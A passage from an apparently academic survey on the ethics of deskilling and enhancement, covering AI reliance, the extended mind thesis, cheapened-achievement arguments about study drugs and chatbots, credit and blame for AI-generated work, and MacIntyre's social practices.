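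This difficulty only partly weakens the case against deskilling. Reasoning and close relationships appear on most lists of what makes a life good, so critics who defend the capacities behind them have wide agreement, though not proof, to support them. Their case is weaker for memory or a sense of direction, because the lists differ on these.

Von Kriegstein's own objection is that perfectionists cannot explain the value of success. Someone who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence may reach a false belief, yet they have exercised reason as fully as someone who reached the truth. This matters when a tool is more accurate than its user. A perfectionist can say what a doctor loses by leaving diagnosis to software, but needs another value to explain what the patient gains.

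### Skills that other people can keep for us

Appiah, in his 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*, also thinks some capacities are special, but he begins with how little anyone can do alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell one from a beech, because other people could. Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, since it takes the skills of foresters, miners and chemists, among others. Even Andrew Wiles relied on results he hadn't rederived himself when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. People depend on one another's skills, so losing a skill may do someone little harm if others reliably have it.

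Appiah separates kinds of deskilling. Some skills become obsolete because their equipment is gone, as Morse code did with the telegraph. Others were drudgery, such as scrubbing laundry by hand. A neuroscientist he knows uses AI to draft grant proposals and doesn't care if he gets worse at writing them. Deskilling can also open a job to more people. In the Boston bakery Sennett described, the old ovens burned the bakers' arms and the heavy trays strained their backs. After the bakery computerized, women and people from many ethnic groups worked there, though for lower wages.

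Appiah worries more about what he calls erosive deskilling, in which basic mental or perceptual abilities waste away through overreliance and nothing makes up for the loss. This can use up a society's reserve of abilities that people seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. Not everyone needs to keep these abilities, however. If satellite navigation fails, a few sailors who can use a sextant may be enough to guide a fleet.

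A network can't make up for constitutive deskilling, the loss of judgment, imagination and empathy, because one person's empathy doesn't make their neighbour empathetic. Appiah writes that these capacities "aren't backups; they're daily practices." He expects the loss to be gradual. People would start to frame questions in a way that suits the system, pick from the answers it offers, and settle for a fluent phrase where they once searched for the right word.

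Appiah says little about why these capacities belong on the list and others don't, so he shares the perfectionists' difficulty. He describes them both as the capacities that make us human and as capacities whose loss would change who we are, but these descriptions don't always fit the same things. A baker who has judged bread by eye and nose for thirty years may well think of that craft as part of who they are, though nobody lists baking among the core human capacities. Writing also changed who people were, and Appiah counts that as a gain overall, so he needs to explain why some changes diminish people.

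### Skills that autonomy depends on

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, uses autonomy as its test instead of human nature. Autonomy here means people's ability to direct their own lives, individually and together. The paper finds nothing wrong with using a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner, but does find something wrong with asking a language model which candidate to date, or with relying on one when writing an academic essay for the first time. It argues that people should avoid losing three classes of "fundamental skills":

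- general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life
- skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions
- skills that AI cannot simulate in the first place, such as moral thinking and making decisions based on values.

The most direct of the paper's four arguments is based on the value of autonomy. Someone who lets a chatbot choose their partner may be happy with the result, but they haven't made the choice. This is an objection to handing over a decision, not to asking for advice, which may leave a person better able to decide.

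Everyone depends on farmers and electricians, so the argument from unhealthy dependence needs a way to tell which dependence is unhealthy. A plausible answer is that it is unhealthy to depend on something else to work out what one wants, but that makes it an argument about autonomy again.

An extreme version of the practical argument for a backup uses the case of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronic equipment. It shows a weakness in Appiah's point about reserves, since a few experts cannot cover for everyone if all the machines stop at once. But it doesn't single out the skills on the paper's list, because after such a disaster people would need to grow food and set broken bones at least as urgently as they would need to deliberate.

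The fourth argument appeals to the right to an open future, which philosophers usually ascribe to children. Under this right, adults should not close off choices that a child may later want to make. That is a good reason to worry about never-skilling, but not to stop a sixty-year-old from letting a skill go.

The proposal's least secure category is skills that AI cannot simulate. If moral thinking were included only because machines couldn't do it, it would have to be removed once they could. A better reason is that people should make moral decisions themselves even if a machine would make them well.

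### If the tool is part of the mind

Some philosophers would deny that a person who relies on a tool has lost anything. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers its address on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. In their view, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Their general principle is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking when it does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head.

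If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's memory for addresses has moved to paper, and experiments that test people after taking away their tools would be misleading. They say that removing the tool lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. They answer the objection that real thinking has to be portable by saying that a calculator would meet this condition if people always carried one. People now routinely carry one on their phones.

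The extended mind thesis is about what belongs to one person's mind. Appiah's networks are closer to distributed cognition, which *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes as the coordination of mental work across people, tools and established practices. Someone can accept that society's knowledge is spread out this way without believing that Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

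Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He consults it constantly, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They think the Internet would probably fail the test for most people.

A chatbot can easily be always available. Automatic acceptance is harder because, as Margondai and colleagues point out, sensible users don't believe whatever a language model produces. They conclude that people who use a chatbot well consult it rather than make it part of their minds. This implies that careless users come closest to having extended minds. Users also can't have accepted an answer before the chatbot generates it. Clark is more optimistic. He and two colleagues have argued that systems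 that retrieve stored documents before answering fit the thesis well. A chatbot that only searched its user's own notes would be fairly close to Otto's notebook.

Otto can also read every page of his notebook and keep it as long as he likes. People who use an online AI can't inspect most of what shapes its answers, and the company can change or withdraw the AI. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar worry, that someone might take the notebook, and reply that a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain. But companies replace their models much more often than surgeons alter people's memories. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable.

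Accepting the extended mind thesis does not remove the worry about dependence, and may make it more serious. A user whose mind extends into an AI system may have kept the skill, but a company controls part of it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that even if AI only supports a user's reasoning and isn't part of it, anyone who disrupts that support owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

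Tools also differ in how much thinking they leave to the person. In the game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds, so players press the button partly to see whether the shape will fit. They still decide where it goes, whereas a student who gets a finished essay from an AI may decide very little.

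Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI as Part of Self*, even though they want designers to treat AI as part of the user's self. They think the danger is unstructured delegation, in which people hand over evaluation along with the rest of the work and have no new role in which they still use their judgment.

### New skill in directing AI

Defenders of AI can also accept that people lose skills but argue that they gain others. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a new skill they call orchestration expertise, the ability to direct AI, judge its work and take responsibility for the result, even when one couldn't have produced it oneself.

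The main example is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience in restaurants. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it didn't work. She made progress when she asked ChatGPT to teach her the steps and checked its results against her own records. She noticed when she got figures for the whole financial year instead of the specific days she had asked for. Other professionals in a WhatsApp group helped her with problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve.

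Rousse and Scapini describe three stages in acquiring the new skill. In "awakening", people realise their old intuitions are no longer enough. In "calibration", they learn through practice when to trust the AI. In "reimagination", they ask whether the work should still be organised in the same way. Maya mostly illustrates awakening and calibration.

Maya's story is a single case from one author's consulting work, so it cannot show how often this happens. She also caught the errors with her old skill, and someone who knew nothing about the restaurant's accounts might have accepted the wrong figures. Rousse and Scapini acknowledge the problem and cite evidence that firms are hiring fewer junior staff in jobs exposed to AI. If beginners no longer get the experience that Maya had, fewer people will be able to direct AI well later. Rousse and Scapini recommend protected junior posts, with regular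 human review and shared collections of AI mistakes.

carlolc thinks people can learn to judge work without learning to produce it. A football coach is often a mediocre player, and a good editor may be unable to write a novel. But a mediocre player has still played, and most editors have written a good deal. The weak debugging of Shen and Tamkin's AI users also counts against carlolc. carlolc's answer is that teachers should make students judge AI's work and correct them when they judge badly. That might succeed, but it would take deliberate teaching, so the new skill cannot be relied on to appear by itself.

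A new skill may also fail to replace what was valuable about the old one. Rousse and Scapini describe how the eight-year-old daughter of one of them made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and Suno, an AI music generator. A friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini reply that she learned to guide the tools and to tell when the lyrics didn't express what she wanted. This is a good answer if she wanted to express something, but she didn't learn to compose music in the usual sense.

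### Four skills compared

The criteria give different answers for different skills:

| Skill | Practical reasons to keep it | Perfectionism | Appiah's kinds | Fundamental skill? | Is the tool part of the mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Weak, except for rough checks | Other reasoning can take its place | Mostly drudgery | No | Plausibly, if always at hand |
| Finding one's way | Moderate | Depends on the list | Reserve skill | Probably not | Plausibly, while it works |
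| Writing an argument | Weaker as AI improves | Strong case for keeping it | Constitutive if judgment goes with it | Yes, for learners | Rarely, if AI supplies the argument |
| Consoling a friend | Weak | Strong case for keeping it | Constitutive | Only as moral thinking | Makes little difference |

How much calculators erode mental arithmetic depends a good deal on when people start using them. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) rates the calculator as neutral for people who have already mastered arithmetic. Someone who understands multiplication can notice that a bill is ten times too high, but a child who has always used a calculator may not. Appiah recalls that when colleagues brought the physicist Victor Weisskopf computer printouts, he told them that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did. A feel for the size of numbers and an understanding of what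 a calculation does are worth keeping, even if speed at long division isn't.

Navigation is harder to classify. It isn't distinctively human, since many birds do it better than people, but a perfectionist might still count it as essential to a creature that moves around. Most people accept a map app's directions without much thought, so the app meets the condition of automatic acceptance better than a chatbot does. But the app stops helping when the battery runs out, and a hiker alone on a mountain cannot rely on someone else to navigate. For a commuter the loss seems small, unless the decline in spatial memory among habitual users of satellite navigation also affects other things they do.

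The skill of writing an argument is most worth keeping for people who are still learning to reason. Appiah says that writing a term paper teaches students to build an argument step by step and to weigh evidence, in a way that conversation can't easily match. carlolc replies that students can also practise thinking in seminars and oral examinations. A reader of the post answered that a machine that lifts weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. That is a good comparison, but people can exercise in more than one way. Students may lose little by writing fewer essays if they have to defend a position aloud for an hour, but they lose a great deal if they do neither. An experienced lawyer who lets AI draft a routine letter is more like Appiah's neuroscientist with his grant proposals.

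Consoling a friend is the clearest case of a skill whose loss would be a real loss, because much of what the friend wants is for this particular person to pay attention and take trouble. The practical reasons for keeping a skill are weakest here, since AI may find better words and is nearly always available, but better words cannot make up for a lack of attention and effort. Even if the chatbot counted as part of the sender's mind, the friend might still be hurt to learn that the message took four seconds. But AI need not replace the effort. Someone afraid of saying the wrong thing to a bereaved friend could ask a chatbot what grieving people often find hurtful, and then go and sit with the friend. They would still be doing the consoling themselves, and might be better at it the next time.

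## Achievement: whether enhanced success is worth less

Many critics think that success with an aid is worth less than the same success without it, even when people's skills stay intact. This is a more serious objection to study drugs than the objection that they deprive people of practice, because people who take them still do the work themselves.

Gordon and Dunn (2021), in *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement and Cheapened Achievement*, describe two writers who each produce an excellent autobiography in six months. One relies on coffee and willpower. The other takes a powerful daily drug that improves focus and memory and reduces the need for sleep. The books earn the same money and acclaim, but the second writer may seem to have achieved less.

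### The argument and where it comes from

Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, set out the reasoning in two premises:

1. When people reach an aim by using an enhancer, this undermines their reaching it through substantial effort and ability of their own.
2. The value or praiseworthiness of an achievement depends on substantial effort and ability of one's own.

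Therefore the enhancer undermines the value or praiseworthiness of the achievement.

Critics who say that enhancement "undermines" the value of an achievement often don't specify whether it removes all of that value or only some. Their conclusion is also only one reason against enhancing, and other reasons may outweigh it. Gordon and Dunn point out that if a drug helped a researcher cure a cancer sooner, the achievement's reduced value would matter very little compared with the suffering prevented.

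A version of the argument appears in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Besides his famous experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experience they liked, Nozick imagined a transformation machine, which would turn them into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. He thought many would be reluctant to use it repeatedly because they would eventually have no limits left to strain against.

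Later critics applied this thought to real drugs. Kass worried that the drugs separate performance from effort and so make success trivial. Sandel wrote that hitting seventy home runs on steroids is something less than hitting them through training, and that as the drug's role grows, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". The philosophers John Harris and Nicholas Agar put more weight on the possibility of failure, which a good enough enhancer might remove. Carter and Pritchard (2019), in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, illustrate the worry with a video game played using a cheat code that removes every obstacle. The player can hardly lose, so it is hard to see why anyone would care about winning.

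Testing the argument requires an account of achievement, and Bradford's is the most developed. On this account, an achievement has a process and a product, such as years of research and the cure they lead to. In a marathon, the two are the same. The process must be difficult, which for Bradford means it takes intense effort, and the person must competently cause the product. People do this when their activity brings about the product and they have enough justified true beliefs about how it does so. Understanding the overall method counts for more than knowing isolated facts.

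Bradford uses mountain climbing to illustrate the value of difficulty. Standing on a summit isn't worth much in itself, and someone who gets there by helicopter has done nothing especially valuable, so the climb's value seems to come from its difficulty. On this account, an enhancer could spoil an achievement by making the process too easy or by taking over the person's part in causing the result. Some critics add that a success could be both difficult and the person's own doing and still be hollow.

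### Making success too easy

Paganini's caprices are hard to play, but the violinist Jascha Heifetz could play them without effort. Bradford accepts that playing them was therefore no achievement for Heifetz. If Nigel, a violinist who would normally struggle with the caprices, takes a drug and plays them as easily as Heifetz did, then by the same reasoning this isn't an achievement for Nigel either.

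Few enhancers are like Nigel's drug. Opponents of the argument prefer the case of Susan, a physics student who keeps losing her place and rereading passages. She takes a drug that helps her concentrate, but she still studies very hard, and when she eventually becomes a physicist, she has plainly achieved something. The study drugs now on sale have modest effects at best, so most of their users are in Susan's position.

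A critic can still make the weaker claim that Susan would have achieved more if she had succeeded without the drug. That may well be true, but running shoes, good trainers and natural talent also reduce the effort that success takes, and few people think that these pose a special threat to achievement. The comparison also assumes that Susan would have succeeded without the drug. Carter and Pritchard imagine Moddy, who solves a hard mathematical problem only because modafinil keeps her working past the point at which she would normally have given up from tiredness.

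Many people will find it odd to say that Heifetz's playing was no achievement, and some philosophers define difficulty differently to avoid this conclusion. Hurka thinks difficulty can depend on how much skill and ingenuity an activity needs. Von Kriegstein counts an activity as difficult if most adults of average ability would probably fail at it. Carter and Pritchard call a success a strong achievement if it requires great skill or overcoming a serious obstacle. Raising an arm is normally only a weak achievement, but it becomes a strong one if someone is holding the arm down.

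These definitions count Heifetz's performance as an achievement, but they may also count Nigel's, which is awkward for critics of enhancement. They can answer that Heifetz's ease came from years of effortful practice, while Nigel skipped at least the last part of that work. This seems right, and it means that we can't judge how much effort a performance took just by watching it.

### Whose success it is

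Sandel's remark about the pharmacist raises the separate question of whether an enhanced success belongs to the person at all. Sometimes it doesn't, as in the case of Larry, who wants to give to the charities that do the most good but tends to pick ones that give him a warm glow. Peter secretly puts a drug in Larry's tea that corrects this tendency, and Larry starts giving to the most effective charities. Even if Larry tries hard, he hasn't competently caused the result, because he has no idea what is causing his choices.

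Most people who enhance themselves know what they are using. Bill, for example, wants to give more effectively, so he has a device implanted in his brain to help him resist parochial beliefs about whom he should help. He knows what it does, and he still has to work at giving well. He may not understand how the device works, but gifted people rarely understand how their talents work either. Requiring that understanding would rule out many ordinary achievements.

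The critic might say instead that the improved capacity, and not Bill, produced the result, but this is hard to make sense of. We say that Heifetz played the caprices, not that his talent did, and it isn't clear why a capacity should count as less a part of someone because it came from a surgeon rather than from their parents.

Sometimes the credit for an enhanced success should be shared. If engineers gave a swimmer artificial fins, and neither she nor they fully understood how the fins worked with her body, a record she set might be an achievement of the whole group. The achievements of athletes who depend on coaches and nutritionists are already shared in a similar way.

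### Hollow successes and pointless effort

If an enhanced success is difficult and is the person's own, critics who call it hollow need a theory of value on which it could be worthless. None of the main theories singles out enhanced successes in this way. Bradford, a perfectionist, holds that achievements are good because they exercise reason and the will. Every achievement does this, so on this view none is worthless. Other philosophers think achievements are good for people because they fulfil goals or redeem sacrifices. Susan's success fulfils a goal and may redeem large sacrifices. If only pleasure matters, a joyless success may be hollow, but it would be equally hollow without the drug.

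The view that effort is always valuable also faces a difficulty. Tony has a headache, so he has to try harder to concentrate on the paper he is writing, but hardly anyone would say that this gives him a reason to refuse a painkiller. A critic of enhancement might reply that some sources of effort, such as pain, are not worth keeping, and then try to limit these to illnesses, so that Tony may take his pill but Susan may not take hers. But if Susan can't concentrate because her partner has just left her, she isn't ill, and her heartbreak doesn't make her struggle with physics more worthwhile.

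Whether an aid diminishes an achievement, then, depends on which effort it removes. The effort of following a proof is part of what makes understanding physics an achievement, but the effort of staying awake mostly isn't. A drug that removes only the effort of staying awake takes little or nothing from the achievement.

### Whether a chatbot is like running shoes

The comparison with running shoes works for drugs because the person taking them still does the task, just as a runner in better shoes still runs the marathon. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has not written it, and is more like a runner who takes a taxi.

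According to Rousse and Scapini, AI now lets novices produce work at an expert's level. On Bradford's account, a novice who does this with one short prompt has achieved very little, because the process took no effort and the novice, who knows that typing a question produces an essay, may not know why its argument holds. Von Kriegstein's definition gives the same result, since a task is no longer difficult in his sense once most adults could do it by asking an AI. The strong version of the argument, that there is no achievement at all, is therefore true of some uses of AI, though it fails for most drugs.

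Using AI doesn't always take away the user's achievement. Maya, the accountant who spent up to three months learning to build a revenue report with ChatGPT's help, put in a good deal of effort and understood what she was checking. Her achievement was real, though smaller than if she had worked out all the code herself.

If the essay isn't the student's achievement, perhaps it is the AI's. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that AlphaGo met Bradford's conditions when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the achievement was its own. This is hard to accept if difficulty means felt effort, since we have no good reason to think AlphaGo felt any. And if achievements are valuable because they exercise characteristically human capacities, it is unclear what would make a machine's achievement valuable.

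### If the aid becomes part of the person

Carter and Pritchard also have a more ambitious defence. They think critics wrongly assume that people deserve credit only for what they do with abilities inside their own bodies. If the extended mind thesis is right, a device can become part of someone's thinking when the two work closely together, with constant feedback between them. Their example is Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. Doctors at a children's hospital wore it for four weeks and reported that they dealt faster and more effectively with unfamiliar medical terms. If the glasses become part of how a doctor thinks, the doctor deserves credit for the result.

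Gligorov (2023), in *Not Extended, but Enhanced*, objects that this leaves undefended the drugs and genetic changes that worried Kass most. They work inside the body, so a theory about notebooks and glasses doesn't cover them. Gligorov drops the extended mind and keeps the idea of integration. On this view, a success belongs to someone if it comes from reliable ways of thinking that fit their character as a thinker. A detective who takes modafinil to work on an old case all night still looks for clues and weighs them as she always has, so she deserves the credit for solving it.

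A drug that suddenly gave the detective a perfect memory of her whole life would be a harder case. She might distrust her new memories, or stop taking notes and start solving cases differently. Gligorov doesn't think even this would settle the matter, because detectives also change how they think as they gain experience. No existing drug has an effect that large.

Philosophers have suggested that people integrate an aid by learning how reliable it is, noticing when it goes wrong, and otherwise using it without thinking about it. Gordon and Dunn argue that this is risky with stimulants, because integration takes time and people who take stimulants regularly may need higher and higher doses and may become dependent. Users therefore have to choose between risking dependence and taking the drug too rarely to make its results their own. Gordon and Dunn accept that a future drug might avoid this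 problem, and suggest that researchers look to devices instead.

Their dilemma is a serious problem for a drug that changes how someone thinks. It is less of a problem for modafinil if Gligorov is right about the detective, because a drug that only keeps her awake doesn't give her a new way of thinking to integrate.

These arguments give little support to the claim that a student who has a chatbot write an essay has achieved something. If the chatbot were part of the student's mind, as the extended mind thesis might allow, the student would in a sense have written the essay, but writing it would still have taken no effort. Carter and Pritchard might reply that great skill is enough for a strong achievement, as it was for Heifetz. But if the chatbot's skill counted as the student's, anyone with an internet connection would be a highly skilled writer.

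### Becoming a better person with help

Gordon and colleagues test the argument on people who use technology to improve themselves morally. They imagine Alison and Beth, who both lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising, and becomes patient and honest. Beth takes a pill that gives her the same character at once. Gordon and colleagues agree that the pill probably makes Beth's achievement worth less. They cite Lucas, Douglas and Faber (2024), who found that people gave less praise for good acts that resulted from this kind of enhancement, apparently because they thought less effort was involved.

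But they consider Beth's pill unrealistic. They call it a determinative enhancer because it brings about the moral change by itself. A facilitative enhancer only helps people make that change themselves. If a drug made the moral lessons of Tolstoy's novels easier to grasp, for example, people would still have to read the novels and think about them. Gordon and colleagues argue that the first premise is false of facilitative enhancers and discuss three such enhancers that they consider plausible.

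The first is psychedelic drugs, taken with preparation and support. In a trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, one participant described realising that she wasn't essentially a "smoker". An insight like this gives people a reason to change, but they still have to act on it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some users keep authoritarian views or become radicalised after taking psychedelics, and take this as a sign that the drugs don't determine the outcome. That means those who improve can still claim it as their achievement, but it also gives some reason to doubt that psychedelics are moral enhancers at all, if they can strengthen bad attitudes as easily as good ones.

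Virtual reality might help people imagine other lives. Dunivan and colleagues (2024) showed people an immersive film about refugee children and found no direct increase in empathy or compassion compared with a control film, but they did find changes in how people reasoned about moral questions. Viewers still have to think about what they have seen, so any improvement is largely their own achievement.

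"Socratic AI", a proposal by the philosophers Lara and Deckers, would ask users questions, give them information and point out flaws in their arguments. It would have no built-in moral position, and users would make the final decision. In this way, it resembles GPT Tutor, which gave the Turkish pupils hints instead of answers. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the cheapened achievement objection loses much of its force against all three aids if they work roughly as their supporters hope. But people may not use AI as its designers intend, and someone who asks a chatbot what to do and simply does it is closer to Beth than to Alison.

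Even with a facilitative enhancer, an insight might also come without effort. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt have suggested that praise depends on being committed to a worthwhile goal and giving something up for it, not on effort as such. Someone in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Resistance and looking after his mother might decide instantly, but he would give up something important either way. On this view even Beth may deserve some praise, since she knowingly gave up the advantages of cheating. People who would have had to put up with Alison's temper for years might also wish that she had taken the pill.

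### More blame than credit

People who use AI may get less credit when things go well without getting less blame when things go badly. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that this is because people usually have to show effort or talent, or make a sacrifice, to deserve credit, but need only be careless to deserve blame. Someone who publishes a chatbot's false medical advice without checking it is to blame for the harm. If the advice happens to be good, they deserve little credit because they did so little work.

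Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees. They analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online, where it either helps or harms many people. Some read that Robin had written the post unaided, and others that Robin had used a standard language model or one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

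Participants gave Robin less credit for a helpful post with the standard model than without AI, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) For a harmful post, using AI didn't significantly reduce the blame in any of these three countries, and British participants blamed Robin more with AI than without it.

When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, participants did not give Robin significantly less credit than for a post written without AI. Robin did no more work on the post than with the standard model, so participants seem to have credited Robin for the earlier writing, much as one might credit Heifetz for his years of practice. The experiment does not show how people judge careful users, because Robin only skimmed the post. It also measured how much credit people think Robin deserves, which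 may differ from how much Robin deserves.

The asymmetry could make some jobs less rewarding. An analyst who used to write reports and now checks an AI's reports may get the blame for every error that slips through, but little credit for a good report. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI opens gaps where useful results are no longer anyone's achievement. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this could mean either that automation may open such gaps or, more strongly, that it leaves workers with fewer chances to achieve things overall. The first claim can be true without the second, because new chances may appear as old ones go. For instance, finding a subtle mistake in a fluent report can be difficult, and the analyst deserves credit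 for it even if nobody notices. Whether there is a net loss depends on what the analyst does with the time the AI saves.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to disclose substantial use of AI, partly so that readers can give credit accurately. They would not ask authors to disclose that an AI had suggested a title or shortened a few sentences. They disclosed their own use of ChatGPT for brainstorming.

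### Choosing the hard way

When an aid makes a task easy, people can look for a harder one. Carter and Pritchard expect that someone who finds mathematical puzzles easier after enhancement will move on to harder ones, and so end up with greater achievements. This is a good answer for drugs, but it is less convincing for an AI that can solve the harder puzzles too.

People can also decline the aid. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could more easily carry the ball to the hole, but accepts the rule against this because without it there would be no game. Better technology doesn't threaten achievements of this kind. People still play Go after AlphaGo's victory, and sprinters still race even though aircraft are faster.

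Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) builds on Suits to defend a future in which people who no longer need to work find achievement in games. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme possibility, in which technology makes even leisure activities unnecessary as a means to anything. Nobody would have to exercise to be fit, for example, if a pill worked better. People could still take on voluntary difficulties, as long as the effort was part of the aim. Someone who wanted to run a marathon would still have to run it, even if a pill had made them fit enough.

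Games can therefore supply the difficulty that Bradford values, but they can't fully replace needed work, because needed work also matters to someone else. A nurse who eases a patient's pain has done something difficult and useful, whereas a golfer has usually done only something difficult. People also can't turn needed work into a game whenever they like, because they are free to choose a harder method mostly when it doesn't harm anyone else. A surgeon who declined a safer tool for a greater challenge would wrong the patient.

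Suits saw the problem himself. At the end of his book, people in a world without needs decide that a life of mere games isn't worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses made by computers, and that scientists need to solve old problems again.

Preferring what people make by hand can be reasonable, however. Victoria University of Wellington's *On the virtues of effort* (2025) points out that we are rightly more impressed by a friend's homemade bread than by a factory loaf that tastes the same. We value the homemade loaf partly because our friend took the trouble to make it. In such cases the effort is useful to someone else, so the baker isn't just playing a game. But this applies only to work where other people care who did it. Most patients, for example, care more about getting an accurate diagnosis than about how hard their doctor worked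 to reach it.

It is also uncertain how many people would choose difficulty. Jeff Behrends, a philosopher quoted in the Harvard Gazette (2025), says that on nearly all the main views of a good human life, it typically involves a struggle for achievement. Another contributor doubts that most people care enough about skill for its own sake to maintain their skills once they can easily outsource the work. *The AI-extended student mind* (2026) proposes making early university courses more like games, so that students come to see the struggle as rewarding. This may help some students, but unlike most golfers, they also depend on the activity for marks and jobs.

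Declining an aid can put people at a disadvantage when others use it. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a student who works hard on every sentence but produces a paper no better than that of a classmate who cheated with AI. The first student has achieved more but won't get a better grade for it. Marathon runners don't have this problem, because the organisers disqualify anyone who takes a taxi.

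## Social practices: whether enhancement changes the activity itself

Some critics think that drugs and AI can change a whole activity, so that people keep its name and get the results they wanted but stop doing what made it worth doing. Similarly, a runner who took a taxi to the finish would not have run a marathon, even with no rivals to cheat. This objection is about an activity that many people share, whereas the objection that enhancement devalues achievement is about one person's success.

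### Practices and internal goods

The idea of a social practice comes mainly from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *After Virtue* (1981) he defined a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth aiming for. Chess, farming, physics, painting and architecture are practices in this sense, but bricklaying is not.

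MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who loves sweets but doesn't care about chess. An adult offers the child sweets for playing once a week, and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, they have every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. In time, though, the child may come to enjoy the analysis, the imagination and the contest, which they would lose by cheating. MacIntyre calls these internal goods. People can get them only by playing chess or something very like it, and only experienced players can judge them well. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many other ways.

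Suppose a child who plays chess for sweets has an earpiece connected to a chess program. They win every game and collect all the sweets, but they never work out a move, so they get none of the goods internal to chess. A drug that helped the child concentrate would still leave them to choose the moves. This worry, like the one about loss of skill, therefore applies most directly to tools that do the work in a person's place.

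The aid can also harm people who never use it. If half the members of a chess club wear earpieces that relay a computer's moves, the other half will struggle to find opponents who choose their own. A new opening idea, by contrast, benefits everyone who plays chess.

Maartje Schermer, a Dutch philosopher, applied the notion of internal goods to enhancement in 2008. In her view, the trouble with a shortcut is that people who take it may skip an activity rich in such goods, not that the shortcut is easier.

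### Classifying activities by their point

Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent (2014), in *Who Should Enhance?*, developed this idea into a method for deciding when people may use cognitive enhancers. They assume the drugs are safe and effective, so that the answer doesn't depend on side effects.

One argument starts from the claim that every activity has a point. On this view, an activity is goal-directed if its main point is an outside goal. Surgeons want to heal people, for example, and airline pilots want to get passengers safely to their destination. An activity is practice-oriented if its main point is to do something in a certain way. For example, people run for the sake of running, even when they could reach the same place by bus.

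One suggested way to tell whether an activity is goal-directed or practice-oriented is to imagine removing each of its goals in turn and ask whether the activity would still make sense. Hardly anyone would work full-time as a broker with no prospect of making money, so broking is goal-directed. It would be equally odd to go out with friends whose company one didn't enjoy, so seeing friends is practice-oriented.

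The two kinds of activity have different kinds of rules. A regulative rule sets standards for something that people could do without it, as traffic laws do for driving. A constitutive rule helps to create the activity. Without the rules of chess, people could move pieces around a board, but they wouldn't be playing chess. Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that surgeons can change their methods as much as they like and still be doing surgery, because surgery has no constitutive rules. Marathons do have them, so someone who enters one on roller skates not only gains an unfair advantage but also isn't running a marathon.

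Whether two activities count as the same also depends on how detailed their description is. Motor racing today is the same sport as in the 1950s if described broadly, but a different one if the description includes the speed of the cars and the way people drive them.

This gives critics an argument against a new drug in a practice-oriented activity. If the activity is described in enough detail, people who take the drug are doing a different activity from those who don't. If the older activity has something valuable that the new one lacks, there is a moral reason to oppose the drug, though other reasons may outweigh it.

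Santoni de Sio and colleagues think this argument succeeds in some kinds of education. A course may be meant to teach students to concentrate without outside help, or to plan their work so they don't have to rush at the end. If a drug spared students from learning this, the school would have grounds to forbid it. These grounds apply to students of any age, and they don't depend on fairness, so they apply even to a quiz in which nobody competes. Teachers already reason this way about calculators, which they forbid in tests of arithmetic by hand but may allow in other tests.

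They would allow enhancers in recreation. Someone who does Sudoku alone might take a drug to see how much faster she could solve the puzzles. She would be doing a slightly different activity, but the difference has no moral importance, and people should be free to spend their leisure as they like.

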